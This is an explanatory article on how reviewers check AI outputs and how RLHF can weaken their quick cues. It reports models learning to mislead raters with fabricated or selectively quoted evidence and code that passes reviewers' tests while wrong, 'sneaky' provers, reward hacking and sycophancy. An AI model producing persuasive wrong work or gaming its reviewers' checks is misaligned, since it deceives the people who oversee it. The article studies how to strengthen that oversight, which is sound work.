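A project can check whether quotations still help its reviewers by withholding the quotations at random from some outputs with known answers. If reviewers catch as many errors without the quotations, they can stop reading them. New reviewers may still need them, so the project should look at the results for beginners and experienced reviewers separately.

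## Do quick cues still work once a model is trained on the ratings?

A check can lose its value when reviewers become more skilled, as in the later experiments by Jain and colleagues, or when the model changes. A heuristic needs a cue that is linked to correctness. RLHF can break that link, because a wrong answer that has the cue raters rely on gets as much reward as a right one.

Suppose raters accept any answer that quotes a source. If b is the base rate of wrong answers, p the share of right answers with a quotation and q the share of wrong answers with one, the chance that an answer with a quotation is right is:

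(1 − b)p / ((1 − b)p + bq)

Suppose that before training, 30% of answers are wrong, and quotations appear in 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. An answer with a quotation is then right 90% of the time. The model can win more approval by getting more answers right or by adding quotations to wrong ones. If it only adds quotations, they might appear in 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. An answer with a quotation would then be right 71% of the time, compared with 70% for all answers, and raters who accept answers with quotations would accept 90% of wrong answers instead of 20%.

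Training can also make a cue useless while it improves the model. If the share of wrong answers fell to 10% in the same example, answers with a quotation would again be right about 90% of the time. But raters would learn almost nothing from the quotation, and they would still accept nine out of ten wrong answers. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show that raters can still find the remaining errors.

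*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model answering questions about charts was rewarded only for format. The reward rose 4.7-fold, while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. When the reward also depended on the answer, accuracy rose more than four times as much for each unit of added reward.

Accepting a bad output probably does more damage in training than rejecting a good one. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), a false acceptance rewards a failure and so reinforces it, while a false rejection mainly slows learning.

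### Reviewers before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to detect. Reviewers judged outputs from the same model before and after RLHF, and were not told which version had produced each one.

In one task, a seven-billion-parameter model answered a two-option question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read. Reviewers could see the passage but had only three minutes to judge the answer. The 35 reviewers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and they earned $3 for a right judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. The researchers had already dropped ten people, mainly for low accuracy or for agreeing with whatever the model argued.

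In the other task, a second model of the same size wrote programs. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. They earned $9 for a right verdict if they were fully confident in it, and $1 for a wrong one. A program counted as right only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for its problem, of which there were 34 on average.

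The researchers used three different rewards for training:

- For questions, a task-specific reward model learned from people's judgments of arguments about such passages.
- Also for questions, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena votes.
- For programs, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

The third reward used two tests to imitate reviewers, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. It matched reviewers' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as reviewers matched each other (0.63), and better than the full set of tests did (0.49).

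| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained, reviewers approved more of their outputs, but those outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. With the general reward model, correctness fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). In the task-specific set-up, reviewers ended up doing worse than chance.

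The last column covers only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Since each question had two options, the model chose the same wrong option both times, and only its argument for that option changed. There were about 100 such cases in each set-up, so increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

Reviewers were as careful after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on questions from both versions. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of reviewers, depending on the set-up, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people.

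As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, rewarding them only for choosing the right option on questions and passing all the tests on programs. Correctness improved, and false acceptance rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. Reviewers were often unsure about the answers to questions, by their own account, because nothing had trained the model to argue well. With programs, their confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, not reinforcement learning in general, made the errors more convincing.

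### Which shortcuts stopped working?

Wen and colleagues compared examples from before and after training and read the reviewers' comments. They gave figures for how readable the programs were but did not count how often the other changes occurred.

Consistency became a less useful cue. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, and reviewers noticed the switch. After training, it argued more consistently for wrong answers, and its reasoning errors were subtler.

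Quoted evidence also became a less reliable cue. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the model could supply statistics that seemed to settle the question. It also quoted real sentences from the passage that appeared to support a wrong answer. A reviewer who looked up such a quotation would find it in the passage, and would have to read the surrounding text to see the problem.

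A few simple tests were no longer enough for reviewers to judge the model's programs after it was trained. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, but afterward some passed all three to five. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's program. The trained model also made fewer of the common mistakes that reviewers looked for first, and its wrong programs were harder to read, so reviewers depended even more on their tests.

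The models had learned from other people's ratings or from an automatic imitation of a reviewer, never from these reviewers' verdicts, yet what they learned also worked on these reviewers. An office worker who has never rated an answer can therefore lose a useful cue because raters elsewhere relied on it.

### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously challenge the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found problems that the original paper had not mentioned.

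During training on questions, the model was given only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it judged that about 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the passage. The model therefore usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, which left persuasive writing as the main thing to reward. When the critics repeated the training, the resulting model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

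They then corrected the set-up that used the general reward model by giving both models the full passage, switching to a newer model that could read it, and having that model reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original study. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its correctness no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result may therefore depend on the older model or its instructions as well as on the missing text.

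The correction covers only one of the three set-ups, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human reviewers. They showed that better training can make a model right more often, but did not test whether people would find its remaining errors easier or harder to detect. For programs, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and that a length limit may have encouraged dense code. They would be surprised if these problems explained most of the effect there.

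Wen and colleagues replied that flawed rewards were part of the design. They argued that people with little time cannot check a long article either, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They maintain that the deception was unintended because they neither told the models to deceive nor rewarded deception, but they accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, was not persuaded. The commenter pointed out that the original paper had presented its training as standard practice, and that papers citing it had taken it that way.

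The critics are right that the study can't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. But its measurements of human judgment still stand, because the reviewers accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models. The two sets of results are also compatible, since the model became more persuasive when the judge providing the reward could not see the evidence and more accurate when the judge could. A rater with three minutes and a long document is somewhere between these two cases.

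### Signs of the problem in newer models

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and that this has happened in products. They attribute those cases to feedback from users, as distinct from ratings by paid contractors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o so sycophantic that it praised a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. The book explains that preference data can reinforce such behaviour if it gives too much weight to support and confidence and too little to accuracy. This is a plausible account of one incident, but it doesn't measure how reviewers' accuracy changed.

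Contradictions may also become rarer because developers train for consistency directly. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) recommends this training, partly because a model that explained its behaviour faithfully might report a deceptive intention. The paper concedes that consistency does not guarantee honesty.

Consistency training can make a fault more stable. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested the method on models with several kinds of bad behaviour, including reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a reward instead of doing the task. The training reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. It did so in none of the runs on models with 70 billion, where reward hacking increased on average. The researchers suspect that larger models exploit the reward more coherently. A reviewer therefore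 couldn't treat consistent output from such a model as a sign that the fault was gone.

Nobody seems to have repeated the human part of the study by Wen and colleagues with a current model. Today's models are far more capable and make fewer errors, but the remaining errors could be harder or easier to detect, depending on what they look like.

### Training models to write solutions that people can check

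Rewarding only correct answers does not solve the problem, because a model can learn to reach them in ways that people can't follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

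Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones before the training, but became slower and less accurate as training went on. The decline was steepest on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

Kirchner and colleagues then tried a method in which a small model, called the verifier, stands in for the human reviewer. The verifier had about a thousandth of the computing power of the model that wrote the solutions. Each round of training had two stages:

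1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The large model practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for solutions that are right and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns them for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

The next round starts with a new verifier, which also learns from the previous rounds' solutions, including the sneaky ones. In the helpful role, the reward depends on V, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for solutions to the same problem:

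- If V is above zero and the solution is right, the reward is V.
- If V is above zero and the solution is wrong, the reward is −V.
- If V is zero or below, the reward is −1.

A convincing wrong solution is therefore penalized by exactly as much as an equally convincing right one is rewarded. In ordinary RLHF, both would receive the same reward. Treating them differently requires an answer key, which raters of everyday chatbot answers don't have.

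In the main human study, 75 contractors judged solutions from different stages of training, half of them right and half wrong. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments. Contractors became faster and more accurate as the rounds progressed, and by the end they could judge the helpful solutions as well as they judged solutions from before training. The model also solved many more problems than it had at the start, but its test accuracy was about 60%, compared with 80% for the version trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of performance a "legibility tax".

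Kirchner and colleagues also report that contractors became worse at spotting the errors in sneaky solutions, which suggests that what fools a small verifier also fools people. This evidence is much weaker than the other human evidence. It comes from a pilot study with ten contractors and a one-minute limit, and the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the trend. The main study did not include sneaky solutions, so the evidence that people can judge helpful solutions well does not depend on the pilot.

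In the same experiment, a surface cue stopped working. At the end of the first round, a very small model could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones almost perfectly. Kirchner and colleagues think it relied on easy features such as style. Helpful solutions were mostly right and sneaky ones mostly wrong, so those features were also a good cue to correctness. By the last round, the small model could do little better than guess which role had produced a solution, so a verifier that had learned only the early style would have been useless.

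The verifier's size also matters. One with a ten-thousandth of the large model's computing power made training unstable, and one as powerful as the large model did not become harder to fool. It is unclear how large a verifier should be to stand in for a person on more difficult work.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to remove the loss of performance by dividing the work between two models. A solver trains only to get the right answer. A translator must then put the solver's working into a form that a small verifier can check, without changing the answer.

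The solver was right on 57.0% of 1,024 mathematics problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. Kim and Lee's own version of the older method was right on only 22.3%. They acknowledge that this may be partly because, unlike the solver, it could not reason before writing its solution.

They did not test whether people could check the translations, although the solutions looked shorter and better structured. A translation also may not show how the solver reached its answer. That is acceptable for a reviewer who wants to know whether the answer is right and can check every step, but less so for one who wants to know whether the model was trying to mislead.

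Some widely used models already write readable answers after unreadable reasoning. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* tested 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and stray foreign characters into their reasoning, then wrote a coherent final response. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Within the same family of training methods, larger models tended to reason less legibly. When the researchers cut the reasoning off where it became hard to read, accuracy fell by 53%, so the unreadable part seems to have helped produce the answer. A clear final response is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer could follow the reasoning behind it.

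### Which cues should last?

A cue should last longer if a model can satisfy it only by being right, or if faking it is about as hard as being right. Tone, length, formatting and the presence of a citation fail this test, because the model controls every word of its answer. Consistency is somewhat harder to produce, but the examples from Wen and colleagues show that a model can learn to defend a false answer without contradicting itself.

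A model can't control what an independent source says, but it chooses which source to cite and which sentence to quote, so reviewers are safer if they read around the quotation or find a source themselves. Software that matches quotations to the original text can catch invented quotations but not selective ones. The corrected training run by Chandna and colleagues offers some indirect support for checking against sources. Its reward model had the full passage, and its instructions described a system for marking quotations that matched the passage word for word. However, the run changed several things at once, and its judge was a model. No experiment has trained a model on ratings from people who trace sources and then measured whether tracing still works.

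Some checks are hard to fake because they cover almost everything that matters. Passing two simple tests is much easier than writing a correct program, but passing 34 varied tests is nearly as hard as writing one. The control experiment by Wen and colleagues supports this, since training the model on the full set of tests made reviewers' confidence in their verdicts more accurate. Proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a formal proof, are stricter still. Persuasive writing cannot make them accept an invalid proof, but a reviewer must still check that the formal statement means the same as the original question.

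Checks are harder to prepare for when the reviewer picks them at random after the model has finished. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser who receives a supposedly conflict-free conference schedule from a model. If the schedule breaks at least one of its J requirements, checking one requirement at random against fixed records has at least a 1/J chance of revealing a conflict. This holds however persuasive the model's argument for the schedule is.

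A few random checks can easily miss a rare error, so they are a poor defence against a single dangerous mistake. If a schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, checking five different requirements at random will find the problem only 25% of the time. If it breaks five of the 20, five checks will find at least one of them 81% of the time. Random checks therefore suit outputs with many errors, or reviewers who see many outputs from the same model and want to know how reliable it is.

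It matters that the choice is random as well as late. The reviewers in the study by Wen and colleagues wrote their tests after the model had finished its program, yet wrong programs still passed, probably because people tend to write similar, simple tests. In the same way, if raters always checked the last sentence of an answer, training would mainly reward accurate last sentences. If they picked a sentence at random, a model could reliably earn approval only by getting every sentence right. Nobody has tested this argument about incentives by training a model on such ratings.

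The reviewer also has to carry out each check correctly. Zhang and colleagues proved limits on how often a series of checks leads to a wrong verdict when both the person and the model can make mistakes. Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to pass but a true claim more likely to be rejected. If a reviewer wrongly fails 2% of sound items and rejects an output after one failure, they will reject about 18% of error-free outputs when using ten checks. The researchers tested their approach only with a second model in place of the reviewer. Answers that passed its questioning were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others.

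Another way to protect a check is to keep its results out of training. Shah and colleagues advise the same caution with monitors. This helps only if the check differs enough from what training rewards, since Wen and colleagues kept their reviewers' verdicts out of training and the models still learned to mislead the reviewers.

A check's record on one kind of fault may also be a poor guide to its performance on another. Wen and colleagues tried software that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity on a model they had trained, and it did little better than guessing. A similar method had detected a deliberately planted fault almost perfectly, scoring 0.993, where guessing scores 0.5.

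A project can check whether a cue is becoming less effective by testing reviewers on known errors from each new version of the model. About 100 errors per version would be enough to notice a drop as large as the one with the task-specific reward model, where detection fell from 59% to 35%.

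## How can several quick checks be combined into one procedure?

A single quick check misses many wrong outputs, and it may miss more once a model has trained on the ratings. A project can give its reviewers two or three checks instead, but it must then decide which comes first and what to do when an output passes one and fails another. It can decide both in advance by using a fast-and-frugal tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that reviewers answer one at a time and that can end after any answer.

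### Strict and lenient trees

Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2011), in *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, worked out how the placing of a tree's exits affects its errors. With two checks, there are two possible trees:

- The strict tree rejects any output that fails the first check. Outputs that pass get the second check, and the tree accepts them only if they pass that too.
- The lenient tree accepts any output that passes the first check. Outputs that fail get the second check, and the tree rejects them only if they fail again.

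Longer trees can mix the two kinds of exit. Two trees may ask the same questions in the same order but have different exits. The tree that can reject at the first question where their exits differ is at least as strict as the other, whatever comes later. For example, one five-question tree might have exits that reject at the first question and accept at the next three, while another has exits that accept at the first and reject at the next three. The first tree is at least as strict, even though the second has more chances to reject. The second tree accepts every output that passes the first question, so it can reject only outputs that fail that question, and the first tree rejects all of those immediately.

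In a strict tree, which rejects any output that fails any check, the order of the questions affects only how long the review takes. The same is true of a lenient tree. In a three-question tree with mixed exits, the choice of first question also affects accuracy, and the best check should usually go first. The order of the other two does not affect accuracy.

Making a tree stricter does not always help. Luan and colleagues rearranged the exits of the coronary-care tree using data from 89 patients. The original tree already sent every patient who needed coronary care to the unit, so a stricter version only added false alarms. Discrimination fell from 1.90 to 0.73 standard deviations.

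In simulations with three checks of known quality, trees discriminated about as well as a majority vote (scoring 1.94 and 1.92, respectively) but used fewer checks, an average of 1.75 rather than 2.36. An ideal method that weighed all three checks scored 2.37. When the methods had to learn from examples, the ideal method needed about 200 examples to outperform the trees.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, except the 25% for contradictions, which comes from the small set of explanations that Kim and colleagues used. A reviewer has 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong. A contradiction check takes 20 seconds and rejects 25% of wrong outputs and 2% of right ones. A source check takes 60 seconds and rejects 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. Among wrong outputs, failing one check does not change the chance of failing the other, and the same is true among right outputs.

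In the strict tree, 75% of wrong outputs pass the contradiction check, and 40% of those also pass the source check. The tree therefore misses 6 of the 20 wrong outputs and catches 14. About 88% of right outputs pass both checks, so the tree rejects about 9 of the 80. The contradiction check takes 20 seconds per output, and the source check takes another 60 seconds for the 93 or so outputs that reach it, for an average of 76 seconds per output.

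The last column of the table gives the total penalty if accepting a wrong output adds five points and rejecting a right one adds one.

| Procedure | Wrong outputs caught (of 20) | Right outputs rejected (of 80) | Average seconds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Contradiction check only | 5 | 1.6 | 20 | 77 |
| Source check only | 12 | 8 | 60 | 48 |
| Strict tree | 14 | 9.4 | 76 | 39 |
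| Lenient tree | 3 | 0.2 | 24 | 85 |

The strict tree has the lowest cost, but it saves hardly any time because most outputs pass the first check and go on to the second. It takes 76 seconds, compared with 80 for doing both checks on every output. A tree is quick only if many outputs leave it early. Many do leave the lenient tree early, but it accepts 17 of the 20 errors, and its cost is higher than the cost of 80 for rejecting everything.

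The strict tree would also take 76 seconds if it started with the source check, because that check takes three times as long but rejects about three times as many outputs. In general, a strict tree is fastest if it starts with the check that rejects the most outputs per second. The lenient tree is faster if it starts with the contradiction check, since starting with the source check would take 64 seconds.

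### Matching the exits to the cost of errors

Signal detection theory gives a rule for choosing between the trees. For each pattern of passes and failures, work out how many times more common it is among wrong outputs than among right ones. Reject outputs with that pattern if the ratio is greater than:

(cost of a false rejection / cost of a missed error) × (1 − b) / b

Here b is the base rate of wrong outputs. In the example, the threshold is 1/5 × 80/20, or 0.8. The ratios are:

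| Contradiction check | Source check | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | 75 |
| Fail | Pass | 5.6 |
| Pass | Fail | 4.6 |
| Pass | Pass | 0.34 |

Only outputs that pass both checks fall below the threshold of 0.8, so the strict tree is the best way to use these two checks. If only 2% of outputs were wrong, the threshold would be 9.8, and the reviewer should reject only outputs that fail both. The best tree changes when about 4% of outputs are wrong. A project whose model improves may therefore need to switch to a more lenient tree, even if the checks work as well as before.

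A rough idea of how bad each kind of error is will often be enough to choose a tree. Luan and colleagues simulated decisions in which the tree should have flagged half the cases. When missing one of these cases was five times as bad as a false alarm, the strictest tree earned the most points. When a false alarm was five times as bad as a miss, the strictest tree did far worse than the others.

The same error can also be more or less serious depending on how it was accepted. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025), which simulates stepwise rules such as accepting an AI's advice if the AI is confident and otherwise judging first, gives a medical example. A wrong diagnosis might count as a worse ethical breach if a clinician simply accepted the AI's output than if the clinician had reviewed it. By that reasoning, an error accepted at the first question of a lenient tree could be more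 serious than one that passed every check.

A specialist could recheck the outputs that the strict tree rejects. The tree rejects about 23 of the 100 outputs, so at five minutes each the recheck would take just under two hours, compared with more than eight hours for all 100. If the specialist made no mistakes, the only remaining loss would be from the six errors that the tree missed, or 30 units.

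### When checks weaken or fail together

Suppose the model learns to pass the checks, and detection rates fall to 5% for the contradiction check and 40% for the source check. If correct outputs fail as often as before, the strict tree catches fewer than 9 of the 20 errors, and its cost rises from 39 to about 66.

The contradiction check is then hardly worth the time. Before the change, adding it to the source check reduced the cost by about 9 units per 100 outputs. Now it reduces the cost by less than 2 and takes an extra 18 seconds per output. The reviewers would probably do better to spend those seconds on the sources.

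The project might not notice the problem from its records. The tree would reject about 18 outputs instead of 23, which could look as if the model had improved. To distinguish the problem from a real improvement, the project would have to test the tree on outputs with known errors.

Even the original figures for the source check may be optimistic. If reviewers did only as well as the people who opened a source in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the strict tree with the original contradiction check would cost about 63.

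The calculation also depends on the checks being independent. The strict tree's results could vary widely with how far the errors that the two checks catch overlap:

- If the source check also catches every error that the contradiction check catches, the strict tree catches 12 of the 20 errors, no more than the source check alone.
- If the checks are independent, it catches 14.
- If they never catch the same error, it catches 17.

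Overlap has the opposite effect on a lenient tree, which catches only errors that fail both checks. It would catch five errors with complete overlap and none with no overlap.

In simulations by Luan and colleagues, the trees' average discrimination fell from 2.17 when the checks were uncorrelated to 1.76 when the correlation was 0.6. Some correlation seems likely with AI outputs, because training weakened both kinds of cue at once in the study by Wen and colleagues. A project can measure the overlap by running both checks on known errors and counting how many errors both checks miss. In the example, that would be 6 of 20 if the checks were independent. If the count is nearer 8, the contradiction check is catching almost no errors that the other check misses.

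### Has anyone tested such a tree on AI outputs?

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have given raters of AI outputs a fast-and-frugal tree and measured whether the tree made them more accurate. The worked example therefore shows how the parts of a tree affect each other, but it does not predict what a real project would gain.

The closest evidence concerns a procedure that combines whole verdicts instead of cues. In the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their verdict stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. If each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and all errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is:

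pa + p²(1 − a) + (1 − p)ap

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with the AI. If people are right 75% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the tree would be right 86% of the time and require a second person in 35% of cases.

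*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. The comparison used ten existing data sets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

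The tree's advantage came from cases where the AI was right. When correct advice contradicted a person's own judgment, the person adopted it only 34% of the time, but an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people who received the advice. The tree did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, so the result could reverse for an AI that is often wrong.

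The second person also has to be more accurate than chance. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with 16 arrangements in which the AI explained its advice, and the tree was more accurate than 11 of them. It did worse than three, all of which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task unaided people got right only 51% of the time. Lay raters judging specialist questions may also do little better than chance.

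Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, compared the tree with a majority vote of three people on six data sets. The tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. They also calculated that if people and the AI make nearly identical decisions, the tree cannot be more accurate than both the majority vote and the AI alone, whatever their accuracies.

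The results in both papers come from combining judgments that people had already made. Nobody used the tree, and none of the tasks involved checking a chatbot's answers. An AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the model that wrote the output, which would make their agreement less informative.

### Choosing which claims to check

Both checks in the example treat an output as a single item, but a long answer may contain dozens of claims. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can judge a long text by checking only some of it. Its 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical papers were written by models or people and were typically about 200 words long. Experienced freelancers judged whether the source supported each clause, and a summary's score was the share of clauses supported.

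Judging clause by clause made the freelancers agree more with each other. Their scores for the same summary had an average standard deviation of 7.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 14.0 when they gave each summary a single overall rating.

Krishna and colleagues then calculated the scores each person would have given after judging only a random half of the clauses. Roughly nine out of ten pairs of summaries kept the order they had under the full scores (Kendall's tau between 0.78 and 0.89), but the standard deviation between people rose by 30% to 40%. Giving each person a different random sample worked better than giving everyone the same one.

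Checking half the clauses would probably save less than half the time. In a related test on story summaries, people took a median of 116 seconds per clause for the first five clauses but 41 seconds per clause overall, because they became familiar with the source as they worked. Checking two claims in each of ten documents may therefore take much longer than checking twenty claims in one document.

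Sampling is better for comparing models than for approving a single answer. If an answer contains one false clause, a reviewer who checks a random half of its clauses will miss it half the time. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but the models they tested made plenty of errors. Current models make fewer, so random samples of their answers will more often contain none.

Software can instead direct a reviewer to the claims most likely to be wrong. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, tested a system that ranks doubtful statements in an AI answer, explains what may be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. Each of the 18 participants reviewed two answers and had to make exactly five checks on each, as if preparing the text for a teammate. They used U-Lens for one answer and, for the other, saw only a label on each sentence rating its estimated support as low, medium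 or high.

| | U-Lens | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
| Checks spent on statements without errors (of 5) | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Correct judgments of the checked statements | 72.5% | 62.5% |

The differences in time and wasted checks were statistically significant, but the difference in correct judgments was not. Even when U-Lens had led them to the errors, participants misjudged more than a quarter of the statements they checked. U-Lens clearly helped them find the right claims to check, but it did not clearly help them judge those claims correctly.

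The main risk is that reviewers stop checking unmarked claims. One participant said there was "no way" they would check a sentence the system had not marked. The ranking might also work less well on a stronger model's rarer mistakes, because the answers came from a small model, Qwen3-8B, and Mei and colleagues left out those that were almost free of errors. A project could reserve one of the five checks for a random unmarked claim. Over time, this would show how many errors the ranking misses, although nobody has tested this combination.

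### Pooling quick judgments from several people

A project can also divide its checking time among several reviewers. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,128 US laypeople with three professional fact-checkers on 207 news articles. Facebook supplied the articles, mostly ones that its software had flagged as likely to be misleading or that were spreading widely. The fact-checkers researched every article. The laypeople each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines, though half also saw which website had published each article.

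The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. When eight laypeople saw the publisher's name, their average rating correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower. Without the publisher's name, 12 laypeople were needed for similar agreement. These groups had equal numbers from each side of politics.

A group of 26 laypeople who saw the publisher rated a randomly chosen true article above a randomly chosen other article 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% when all three fact-checkers agreed about the articles, and 74% to 78% when they did not. MIT News reports that this method costs about $0.90 per story.

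Pooling cannot remove mistakes that people share, and such mistakes limited majority voting in the Google DeepMind study. News articles also differ in ways that help a layperson judge them, such as an unfamiliar publisher or a sensational headline. Answers from a single chatbot all have the same publisher and much the same style, so a group of raters may have fewer clues.

Pooling also takes more paid time. Eight people who spend 20 seconds each use 160 seconds in total, about twice as long as one person using the strict tree in the example. It may therefore make more sense to pool judgments only on outputs that pass one check and fail another.

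### Checklists and judging before seeing the AI's advice

If reviewers also get an AI's verdict, the procedure must specify when they see it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting such advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

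Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions. The table shows how people did at picking the ingredient:

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
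| Copied the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but did not significantly change overall accuracy. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people with these designs were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the advice at once. They avoided some of the AI's mistakes but seem to have used its correct advice less. That could be worthwhile if missed errors do serious harm, for the same reason that a strict tree can be.

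On questions the AI got wrong, people using the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment cannot show that answering first is better than waiting. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Answering first also takes longer, as the alien-medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues showed.

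Checklists are another measure of this kind. Buçinca and colleagues mention that doctors use them before settling on a diagnosis, but did not test one. The nearest evidence for AI outputs comes from Hosking and colleagues, who gave crowdworkers a list of errors. The list influenced overall scores but may not have helped people find more errors.

With a checklist, unlike a tree, the reviewer answers every question before deciding. In the worked example, this would take only four seconds longer than the strict tree and would record the results of both checks for every output. A project could use those records to measure how much the checks overlap, so a checklist may be the better choice while the project is still learning how well its checks work.

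### Teaching reviewers when to rely on an AI

Instead of checking every output in the same way, reviewers could learn which kinds of question an AI tends to get wrong. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed software that finds such rules automatically:

1. People do the task without the AI and then with it, which shows where each is more accurate and when people rely on the AI.
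2. The software looks for groups of similar cases in which people would do better if they relied on the AI more, or less, than they do.
3. A language model describes each group in plain words, comparing cases inside and outside the group to make the description more precise.
4. People learn the rules in a training session before they start work.

The training raised accuracy by 5.2% when people used an AI to detect traffic lights in noisy images. It had no effect when they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. Showing people a recommendation to use or ignore the AI on each question, without the training, made them less accurate.

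The question-answering result is more relevant to raters of chatbot answers, and it is discouraging. One possible reason is that a blurred image is easy to recognise, while a question an AI will get wrong may look much like one it will get right. People can also fail to learn a rule that does exist. In an earlier study by the same group, only half the participants accurately described for themselves where a simulated AI made its mistakes, and that half performed significantly better afterwards.
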